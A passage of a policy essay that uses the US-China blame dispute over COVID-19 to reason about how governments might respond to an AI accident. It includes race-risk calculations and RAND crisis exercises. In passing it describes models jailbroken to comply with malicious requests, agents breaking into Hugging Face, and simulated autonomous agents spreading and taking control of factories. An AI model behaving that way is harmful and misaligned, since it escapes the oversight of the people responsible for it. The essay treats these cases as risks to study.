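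The quarrel delayed a United Nations measure that neither government opposed in principle. On March 23 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a ceasefire in all the world's wars to let medical help through, and 171 member states and observers backed a statement of support. In the Security Council, the United States objected to any mention of the WHO, even an indirect one, and China objected to an American passage committing states to transparency and accountability. The Council unanimously adopted a text without either on July 1, a hundred days after the appeal. An essay published by CIRSD, a think tank, calls the ceasefire a victim of bickering between the two powers, though no one can know how many armed groups would have obeyed an earlier resolution.

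The Security Council had acted much faster on Ebola. In September 2014 it held its first emergency meeting on the epidemic and unanimously adopted a resolution the same day, with 130 states as sponsors. The Council praised the WHO's leading role in the resolution and stressed states' duties under international health rules. The United States and China were on better terms then, and because Ebola had broken out in West Africa, neither could use it to accuse the other.

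The quarrel did its most lasting damage to the WHO. President Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave, and President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on taking office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his new term in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The *Fact Sheet* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the WHO's handling of the pandemic as the first reason for leaving. By HHS's figures, the WHO lost a member that had recently paid about $680 million a year. In *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, Rubio and Kennedy, the American secretaries of state and health, accused the WHO of following an agenda "driven by nations hostile to American interests". They also complained that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal and was claiming that the United States owed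 it money.

### How an unknown cause became a foreign one

When nobody knows what caused a disaster, a government can favour the explanation that suits it. In late January 2020 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported that the virus had probably come from an animal. Four weeks later a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's newspaper questioned whether the outbreak had started at Wuhan's seafood market, and Zhong Nanshan, a respected doctor, said the virus might have come from outside China. By early March the official news agency was repeating this suggestion. The Freeman Spogli Institute points out that within six weeks official media had switched from tracing the virus to an unknown animal to tracing it to an unknown place. In the United States, Senator Tom Cotton had been airing unsupported theories about the origin since January, and a talk-radio website claimed to have proof that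 the virus was a Chinese weapon.

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. *Crisis Exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) applies a similar idea to disasters. It describes officials and their critics competing to convince the public of their account of how serious a crisis is, what caused it and who is responsible. Officials are more likely to stay in office if people believe that the cause came from outside. A foreign cause is the most useful kind for a government whose hospitals are full, because the people it blames cannot vote in its elections.

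The timing in Washington fits this account. Trump praised Chinese transparency in January, when the United States had hardly any known cases and he had just signed a trade deal with Beijing. ABC News' *US-China tensions intensify over comments American military might have brought coronavirus* reported that on March 13, the day after Zhao's accusation, he was still praising China's "data sharing" and brushed off a question about Zhao. Within days, as American cities closed and criticism of his own response grew, he was calling it the "Chinese virus". He dropped the phrase for a while the following week. His knowledge of the virus's origin had not changed much in those two weeks, so politics is the more likely explanation, although Zhao's tweets had also given him a reason to respond.

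Zhao's posts also drew attention in China. Most people there cannot use Twitter, but a hashtag about the posts on Weibo, the Chinese equivalent, had 4.7 million views by noon the next day, and many users praised him, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese foreign ministry spokesman tweets claim US military brought coronavirus to Wuhan*. Support won this way may be brief. Trump lost the election that November despite months of blaming China. But a leader deciding what to say in the middle of a crisis may well accept support that doesn't last.

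Once each government has publicly blamed the other, an investigation no longer looks neutral. When Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of the virus in April 2020, Beijing treated this as an attack and the following month imposed a tariff of about 80 per cent on Australian barley, officially in response to unfair pricing. A team of foreign scientists visited Wuhan for the WHO in early 2021, but their hosts would not give them the raw records of the earliest patients. That July, the WHO proposed a second phase that included laboratory audits, and China refused to take part.

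A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows why an accusation can close an archive even when its owner is probably innocent. Suppose that Beijing does not know what its laboratory records would reveal. Opening them would bring a benefit of 1, in better knowledge and goodwill. If they proved a Chinese laboratory responsible, the embarrassment would cost 5. Beijing gains by opening them if

probability of fault × cost of proven fault < 1

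so it opens them as long as it puts the probability below 20 per cent. Now suppose that Washington has promised to demand trillions of dollars in compensation from whoever caused the pandemic, and the cost of proven fault rises to 20. Beijing then opens the records only if it puts the probability below 5 per cent. A government that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its laboratory was at fault would have cooperated before the threat and refuses after it. To Washington the refusal looks like a confession, though Beijing itself still thinks a leak unlikely.

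Foreign accusations explain only part of China's secrecy. In the first days of January 2020, long before Pompeo or Trump had blamed China, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. As at Chernobyl, officials first hid the problem because they feared their own superiors. The accusations later gave Beijing another reason to keep the records closed and a respectable excuse for doing so. They also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Beijing feared what the records would show or resented being asked for them.

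The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 continued after the emergency ended. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming a laboratory in Wuhan, and less than two weeks later the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Both governments published these accounts before a group of experts advising the WHO reported its findings in June. The group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information the group had asked for.

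### How much of the decline was already under way

Relations between the United States and China were worsening before COVID-19. The United States began imposing broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, in 2019. Americans' views of China, which the Pew Research Center polls regularly, had also shifted.

| Survey | Americans with an unfavourable view of China |
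|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 47% |
| Spring 2019 | 60% |
| March 2020 | 66% |
| Summer 2020 | 73% |

The American polls alone cannot show that the virus changed the trend. The figure rose by 13 points in the year before the pandemic and by another 13 in the year that included its first months. Projecting the first rise forward another year would have given the same 73 per cent for the summer of 2020. That projection is a poor guide, however, because the figure had not moved between 2017 and 2018, and the trade war alone might explain the jump in 2019.

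Other countries provide a better test, since they had the pandemic without the tariffs. Between 2019 and the summer of 2020, Pew found that unfavourable views of China rose from 56 to 71 per cent in Germany and from 55 to 74 per cent in Britain. Britain was also quarrelling with Beijing over Hong Kong, where China imposed a harsh security law that June, but Germany had much less of a quarrel with China. In the American survey that summer, 78 per cent of respondents put at least a fair amount of the blame for the virus's spread on the Chinese government's early handling of it. The pandemic therefore probably made opinion worse, though nobody can say how many of the 13 points it accounts for.

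Even without the pandemic, the United States and China would very likely have kept their tariffs and fought over technology. The American limits on exports of advanced chips, which matter more for AI than anything either government said about Wuhan, came in October 2022, and officials justified them by citing China's military use of computing. The two American withdrawals from the WHO, however, are hard to imagine without the pandemic as a grievance. Without it, the trade deal of January 2020 might also have led to a calmer year, or it might have collapsed over Hong Kong.

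The SARS outbreak of 2003 shows that a Chinese cover-up does not have to lead to a quarrel with Washington. SARS began in southern China, and officials hid its extent for months. Beijing then dismissed its health minister and began to cooperate, and American and Chinese health agencies worked together more closely afterwards. But SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide and nobody in the United States, so no American leader needed someone to blame. A worse AI accident would therefore not necessarily make states more cautious, because more deaths increase the political value of blaming a foreign country as well as the fear of catastrophe.

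### Where cooperation survived

Scientists cooperated better than diplomats during the pandemic, and those in the United States and China kept working together while their governments traded insults. In January 2020 Chinese researchers published the virus's genome, so vaccine developers elsewhere could start work without waiting for a sample. David Reddy, who heads the international association of drug manufacturers, says in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that this sharing "worked incredibly well". In *Consolidation in a Crisis*, Fry, Cai and colleagues (2020) studied papers from the first months of the pandemic and found that the United States and China remained at the centre of international coronavirus research.

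Zhang Yongzhen, the Shanghai scientist whose team first made the coronavirus genome public, did so without official permission, so this was not quite cooperation between states. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. After an AI accident, experts in rival states may also want to exchange what they know, but they will usually work for companies or ministries that can forbid it.

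The pandemic also led to two sets of international rules. The first is a revision of the International Health Regulations, which tell states how to report and respond to outbreaks. The United States and forty other countries proposed changes early in 2022, and the WHO's members eventually sent in more than 300 suggestions. The members adopted a much shorter list by consensus in June 2024, with American support. The changes took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The Trump administration had announced its rejection that July, when HHS complained that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over American policy and did too little about the organisation's exposure to pressure from China. Without the rejection, the amendments would have bound the United States even after it left the WHO.

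The second is the Pandemic Agreement, which covers preparation for future pandemics and access to vaccines, tests and treatments. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*, 124 countries voted for it on May 19, 2025, with none against and 11 abstentions, and the members adopted it by consensus the next day. China voted for it. The American Public Health Association reports that the United States was still a member of the WHO but sent no delegation.

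| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership of the WHO** | Left in January 2026 | Member |
| **Amended health regulations** | Supported them in 2024, rejected them in 2025 | Joined the consensus and has announced no rejection |
| **Pandemic Agreement** | Outside the negotiations | Voted for it |

The Pandemic Agreement does not yet bind any state. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products made from them, and in May 2026 they extended the talks by up to a year, according to the WHO. An eighth round that September achieved little. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the target.

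A dispute between richer and poorer countries is holding up the annex, not the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Poorer countries remember that rich ones bought up the first COVID-19 vaccines, and they want firm guarantees that countries which hand over samples will get the resulting drugs. Richer countries have agreed that 20 per cent of the vaccines made in a pandemic should go to the WHO, but they do not want researchers to have to sign contracts before seeing genetic data, because this would slow the researchers down. A disaster that harms everybody can thus create several grievances, and a treaty can stall over one that has nothing to do with the main rivals.

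The American absence still matters. KBIA reports that Washington is making separate deals in which countries give it pathogen data in return for health aid. Suerie Moon, a global health specialist in Geneva, compares these deals to termites in a house the negotiators are trying to build. A country that can already trade its data to Washington for aid has less reason to wait for a shared system.

The two sets of rules support the hopeful view, since most of the world, including China, agreed to them. But five years after the outbreak, the United States had rejected both, partly because it blamed the WHO and China for the pandemic. An AI agreement could survive without many countries, but it would fail if either the United States or China, the two countries in the race, stayed out.

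### What happened to risky pathogen research

The most obvious reform after COVID-19 was a ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a ban would have sacrificed little, since few scientists do such work and it has produced little of value. Some virologists disagree about its value and say the experiments help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Even so, a ban would not have required any country to give up its security or a large industry.

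The US government was stricter before the pandemic than during it. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. In May 2024 the Biden administration published broader rules that were to apply from May 6, 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an order to replace them. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern" and suspended it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. They had 120 days to do so but missed the deadline in September 2025.

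China passed a biosecurity law in October 2020 that sorts biotechnology research by risk and tightens the supervision of laboratories. Legislators had begun discussing a draft a year earlier, before the outbreak, and the pandemic sped up its passage. No treaty limits these experiments. The two countries' rules are domestic, and neither country gives the other a way to check that its laboratories follow them.

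Blame probably helped to keep the reforms national. China's government could hardly accept foreign oversight of its virus laboratories without seeming to admit that one of them had caused the pandemic. American science agencies were in an awkward position too, because they had funded some of the coronavirus research in Wuhan. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the subject has become so political that the world may now be less able to deal with it than before.

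The American measures aimed at China also reduced what Washington could learn about Chinese laboratories. Because American grants had supported the Wuhan Institute of Virology, officials had a right to ask for its records. The institute did not hand over the laboratory notebooks they requested, and in 2023 HHS barred it from federal funding for ten years. The ban was a reasonable response to a partner that would not account for its work, but it left the United States with no grant to use as leverage in future requests for records. Washington would similarly know less about the AI systems it feared if an accident led it to cut all contact with Chinese laboratories.

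### What would be different after an AI accident

An AI accident could easily have a disputed origin. An agent that attacks a power grid may work through hijacked computers in several countries, and its owner may have stolen the model or built it from someone else's. Both governments would have secrets to protect from the start. The model's name would also tie the accident to a country. The WHO could choose a disease name that left out the city, but an AI model already carries its developer's brand, and the developer's country is well known. If an American criminal crashed a payment system with a Chinese model that anyone can download, politicians in Washington could blame "Chinese AI", which would be right about the model but leave out the criminal.

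In some cases, the evidence about what caused an AI accident would be much better than the evidence about the origin of COVID-19. Nobody recorded the first human infection, and workers had closed and disinfected the Wuhan market before scientists could test many of its animals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a timestamped log of every instruction and action. Investigators who have a copy of the model can also run it again under similar conditions and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Attribution to AI, one of the conditions for an effective warning, could therefore take days instead of years. None of this helps much when people run a model on their own machines, because the developer has no logs to search.

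Complete logs would also make a government's silence more suspicious. In the example of the laboratory records, Beijing could refuse to open them because it did not know what they contained. A developer with complete logs can find out within hours whether its system was responsible. If the logs cleared the system, the developer's government would have a strong reason to publish them, so a government that published nothing would look guilty, with better reason than in the case of the virus. The government could still reply, often truthfully, that the logs contained military or commercial secrets. A rival might also suspect that someone had edited the logs.

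The best way around this may be to decide who investigates before an accident happens, as civil aviation does. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built it has a right to take part. The stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, American investigators joined the inquiry and helped to read the flight recorders in Washington, even though the two governments agreed on little else at the time. The rule gave American investigators access but could not force China to publish the findings. Three years later, Chinese investigators had still published no final report, and the aviation authority cited national security in response to a request for information.

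## Why a disaster can make winning look more urgent

A government that blames its rival for a disaster may go beyond demanding records or compensation and decide that it must get ahead of the rival, whatever it takes. Two arguments lead to that decision. The first is that a system that did great harm by mistake could be used to do it deliberately, so a state should have one before its rival does. This appeals to any state that fears its rival. The second is that the accident shows careless developers are dangerous, so a careful one had better win. This argument also persuades people whose main worry is losing control of AI.

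### Accidents as demonstrations of power

Soviet spies had been reporting on the American atomic bomb for years before the United States used it, and a small Soviet project had been under way since 1943. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme, which produced a working bomb in four years. Stalin had learned from the bombing that the weapon worked and that Washington would use it, though he learned little about the physics.

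In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It could do little more than transmit beeps, but the rocket that carried it could also have carried a nuclear warhead. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a new military research agency, and Congress had voted money for science teaching. American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but the launcher counts for 1962 show that the United States actually had a large lead.

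In both events, a government was deliberately showing what it could do with a machine it controlled, whereas an AI accident would reveal both the system's power and a failure to control it. If the system escaped because a technician had left a network connection open, officials in the rival state could believe that a better-run laboratory would get the power without the escape. If the system had resisted every attempt to stop it, they would have less reason to want one, because theirs might act against them too. The argument from power therefore depends on whether officials think the fault is easy to fix.

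An American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo comes closer to an accident that displays power. On March 1, 1954, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to such tests. But in July the British cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union tested one similar in design to Bravo. Both countries had been interested in the weapon before the accident, so the accident may have influenced them only slightly. Bravo also made the public afraid of fallout, which helped bring about the ban on atmospheric tests, but that took nine years.

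AI developers have already demonstrated such capabilities deliberately. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that his country was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". One analyst, quoted by a company that wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. Anthropic's own reaction is clearer, since the paper calls the model a wake-up call and concludes that the United States should act quickly to secure its lead.

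In "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that governments which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. Alarming them might therefore not lead to restraint, and he calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" for the same reason. In the game's terms, he expects whatever raises C to raise W too. That is plausible for a system that disables air defences, but much less so for one that wrecks its own country's banks and that its operators cannot stop.

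### The case for a careful winner

Aschenbrenner also made an influential version of the argument from care. He thought superintelligence would give its owner an advantage like the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it won a ground war in a hundred hours. He expected China to compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought a tight race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side could stop to check its systems without risking falling behind. A two-year lead would let the United States delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power to safety research, but a two-month lead would leave it "no margin at all for safety". Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal in which both followed safety rules and China received a share of the benefits.

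In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI by developing it quickly and limiting their adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share of the benefits, and they would gradually join.

Neither man has clearly abandoned his position. Aschenbrenner does not seem to have restated or withdrawn his argument in 2026. Dubach checks his forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response Aschenbrenner expected from Washington, and research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens his optimism about safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January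 2026, Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". By September he was calling for slower progress, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he still warns that not building AI "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Kumari (2026) writes in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China while they slow down.

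Both men reason from rivalry with an authoritarian state, and neither uses an accident to show that his own side should speed up. Few prominent advocates of racing do. The closest to it is the claim that dangerous AI is best answered with more capable AI for defence, which companies have made after cyberattacks. The argument from an accident is therefore mostly a prediction about what officials would say, though all its parts are already in circulation. It has four premises:

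1. Somebody will build the technology, whatever this developer does.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are.
3. The careful developer can win, and can stay careful while it races.
4. Its victory ends the danger.

An accident in a rival's laboratory mainly supports the second premise. It could even weaken the first if it frightens the rival into stopping.

### When racing lowers the risk

Suppose the rival is racing. A state that races too wins with probability w, and a state that pauses, which again means carrying on with maximum safety, wins with probability v. If the state wins by racing, the risk of losing control is a. If the rival does, the risk is b. A careful victory carries no risk. The total risk is then

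risk if the state races = w × a + (1 − w) × b

risk if the state pauses = (1 − v) × b

Racing prevents some of the rival's victories, but it also adds danger to the victories that the state could have won carefully. It lowers the total risk only if

b ÷ a > w ÷ (w − v)

For two equal rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model, w is 0.50 and v is 0.18, so the rival has to be about 1.6 times as dangerous. The next table assumes the state's own racing carries a 10 per cent risk.

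| Risk if the rival wins by racing | Total risk if both race | Total risk if the state pauses alone | Total risk if both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 15% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 15% | 16.4% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 24.6% | 0% |

A rival that is 1.5 times as dangerous does not justify racing. Even when the rival is three times as dangerous, racing only lowers the total risk from 24.6 to 20 per cent, while mutual restraint removes it. If careful development carried a 5 per cent risk, mutual restraint would still be safer than a race in every row. A state that cares only about losing control therefore has no reason to race unless its rival cannot be persuaded to hold back, so the argument depends on the first premise.

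The effect of an accident depends on whose risk it reveals. Suppose Washington puts its own risk at 10 per cent and China's at 15, then doubles its estimate for China after an accident in Shanghai. Racing was slightly more dangerous than pausing before the accident, but is clearly safer after it. If the accident exposed a flaw in methods that both countries use, however, Washington should double both estimates. Pausing then remains slightly safer, with a total risk of 24.6 per cent against 25 for racing. An accident in California would raise only the American estimate and weaken the case for racing.

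The threshold also rises with a state's lead. If one state leads by 0.2 in the same model, its chance of beating a racing rival is 88 per cent if it races and 62 per cent if it pauses. The laggard would have to be about 3.4 times as dangerous as the leader before the leader made the world safer by racing, because the leader would probably win even if it paused. If the laggard is the more careful state, the leader has to be only about 1.3 times as dangerous for the laggard to make the world safer by racing. Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, so in this model the Americans who make the argument need a much larger difference in care than two equal rivals would.

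Many of them also fear a Chinese victory in which nobody loses control. Suppose both countries are equally careful, each with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and Washington considers a safe Chinese victory a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. If China races and wins, the expected harm is 28 per cent of a catastrophe (10 per cent, plus a fifth of the remaining 90), or 2.8 times the 10 per cent for an American victory. Racing passes the test even though China is no less careful. An official who says after an accident that the careful side must win may therefore be relying mostly on a dislike of the other side's government, which the accident does not justify.

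### Who counts as the careful one

Anthropic gives several reasons to think Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested how models responded to openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around their safeguards. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

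These differences are large, but they concern misuse. A model that refuses to help a terrorist may still escape its operators' control, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company. The evidence also comes from a competitor and a rival government. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's concern may be sincere, but it would also profit if governments agreed that the most careful company should stay ahead.

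If each state believes that it is the careful one, both will race. Suppose that racing by either country carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but each puts its own risk at 10 per cent. Each calculates that racing will lower the total risk from 16.4 to 15 per cent, so both race, and the true risk is 20 per cent. It would have been 16.4 per cent if either had paused. Neither government has lied or ignored the danger, but together they produce the worst result because each underestimates its own risk.

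Chinese commentators do not accept that American developers are the responsible ones. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, which called Amodei's proposal to slow down an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from the governance of AI. The accusation is about motives rather than whether American laboratories are careful, but a government that believes it will expect American safety proposals to be traps. Falcucci argues in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, that Amodei's language makes this worse. He thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He also cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against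 a shared threat.

Some influential people in China take the danger seriously. *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel's (2024) reply to Aschenbrenner, names Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Both had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, and President Xi had sent Yao a letter praising his work. Brakel also names opponents of restraint, including the science minister. He thought in 2024 that the cautious side was ahead, but Anthropic replied two years later that growing concern among Chinese researchers had not produced American standards of safety. Both observations can be true. A Chinese accident would strengthen these researchers' case for caution at home, unless a rapid American push to develop AI let their opponents argue that China could not risk listening to them.

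Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, disputes the assumption that democracies would use their victory well. It calls Amodei's view of the world "shockingly simplistic" and objects that the power would go to an American president who had recently invaded another country. A state that develops AI carefully can still use it recklessly as a weapon. When Chinese leaders decided whether an American victory was safe for them, they would have to consider both how carefully the United States developed AI and how it might use it.

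### Care during the race and after it

The third premise is that the careful developer stays careful. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that companies are already cutting corners under competitive pressure. Anthropic agrees that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments afraid to regulate them. It therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it hopes to get mainly by denying China chips. If export controls slow China, the United States can win without racing as hard, and v rises towards w. This is a better argument than simply calling for more speed, though Beijing would see the policy as an attempt to keep China permanently behind.

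Racing also makes warnings less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model in which a developer is safe as long as its systems stay below the capability level it knows how to control. Tests can show when a system is about to cross that level, but they help only if the developer can then stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a state in a race loses much of the benefit of its own safety research. An accident is also a warning, and a government that responds by speeding up has less chance to act on the next one.

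In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends a faster and more open race. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither state knows how far the other has got, and that such a race could shorten it. On her view, a long slowdown after an accident might prolong the guessing and miscalculation. The collection's editors leave open whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. But an accident would give both governments more to hide, so it could easily lead to a fast and secret race.

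Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures cost too little to decide the race. If so, a careful developer can win and has almost no reason to cut corners. If a state has a 50 per cent chance of winning by racing and a 45 per cent chance by being careful, the rival has to be ten times as dangerous before racing lowers the risk. An advocate of racing has to claim that safety measures cost enough to lose a state the race, but not so much that the winner couldn't pay for them.

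The fourth premise, that victory ends the danger, fails if the winner cannot control what it has built. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (also published as *The Hopium Wars*) mainly that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop alone while China continues, but asks why Americans should expect to remain in control of an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant.

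A winner that solved the control problem could still face a preventive war or a seizure of power at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rapid changes could pile up until society broke down, or that people could gradually hand over power to machines that did exactly what they were told. These dangers could also arise years after the first AGI. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If the contest never ends, the pressure to cut corners will continue indefinitely.

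Aschenbrenner answers that the winner would impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States promoted the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Moscow rejected its Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control and continued with its own programme. Only an overwhelming lead would make such an offer impossible to refuse, and Brakel expects China and Russia to attack rather than let the United States gain one.

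### If the rival's promise cannot be checked

The strongest reply is that mutual restraint may not be possible. Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could not gain much by secretly building a few more. If both had agreed to have none, either could have dominated the other by secretly building a handful. He thinks an AI agreement would be just as unstable, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. On this view, the first premise can be true even if both governments prefer restraint, since neither can rule out a secret project by the other.

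The formula for the trust threshold shows how strong this reply is. Suppose Washington's racing carries a risk of 10 per cent and China's carries 20. If China keeps its promise, Washington avoids a risk of 8.2 per cent by holding back too. If China cheats, holding back raises the total risk by only 1.4 points. Washington should therefore accept an unverifiable promise if it sees more than about a 15 per cent chance that China will keep it. If China's racing carries a risk of 30 per cent, the threshold is 36 per cent. These figures count only the danger of losing control. If Washington also considers a safe Chinese victory a fifth as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold with China's risk at 20 per cent rises from 15 to 78 per cent. Unverifiable promises are thus a much more serious obstacle for a government that fears losing the race than for one that fears only an accident.

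An accident could also show that the rival really is less careful. A state that is certain such a rival will race, and is at least 1.6 times as dangerous, reduces the risk of catastrophe by racing against it. But the state could also try to make the rival more careful. If both are racing and the rival's risk is 30 per cent, teaching its engineers to lower that to 20 per cent would cut the total risk by 5 points, slightly more than the 4.6 points the state gains by racing instead of pausing. Some safety methods would also help the rival build better systems, so a government would have to choose what to share. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best while the United States has a large lead. After an accident in China, Washington would have to decide whether to offer help at once or wait until it was further ahead.

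## How officials respond in simulated AI crises

No AI accident has yet forced Washington to choose between helping Beijing and trying to get further ahead of it. Researchers have therefore run tabletop exercises, in which they describe an invented crisis to officials and experts and record their advice.

A tabletop exercise can show which options occur to people, what they want to know and where they disagree, but it does not predict what a government would do. The players have a few hours, face no voters or lobbyists, and lose nothing if their advice is bad. Laboratory experimenters can pay people according to their choices and compare many groups that differ in one respect, but organizers of tabletop exercises rarely do either. The most useful moments come when players change their advice because they learned one new fact.

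### Robot Insurgency

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

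Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four groups, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. All 11 players in the fourth group were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third group was. The findings that Smith and colleagues report for every group are therefore the best guide to how officials reacted.

Before the players knew the cause, their advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI agent acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so the players looked for steps that made sense whoever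 was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attackers might have compromised. Fear of further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They thought the two governments should set up in advance a private channel for such emergencies. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Their ideas for countering the agents ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

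The report records no proposal to slow AI development. In every group, at least some players wanted to develop AI for cyberdefence quickly, because they thought only AI could stop similar attacks in future. AI companies have reacted to real cyberattacks in the same way. The players could have suggested restraint in the first turn, when RAND invited them to consider how to prevent another attack. But they were dealing with an emergency, and the notetakers were mainly looking for disputed questions and for capabilities and plans that the government lacked. The lack of a recorded proposal is therefore only weak evidence that officials would reject a slowdown once the emergency was over.

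### Two Moonshots

RAND has also designed exercises that begin with a Chinese advance instead of an accident. In Cyber Surprise, which Girven lists with Robot Insurgency in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, players face a Chinese capability. In Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend 200 billion dollars to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the US government for support.

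Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players in six runs of a simulated AI crisis disagreed about what to do, despite receiving the same information. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, or understanding, with China. (Amodei used the same word for a coalition of democracies that would stay ahead of China.) In the terms of the formal models, the first group gave more weight to W, the winner's advantage, and the second to C, the perceived cost of catastrophe.

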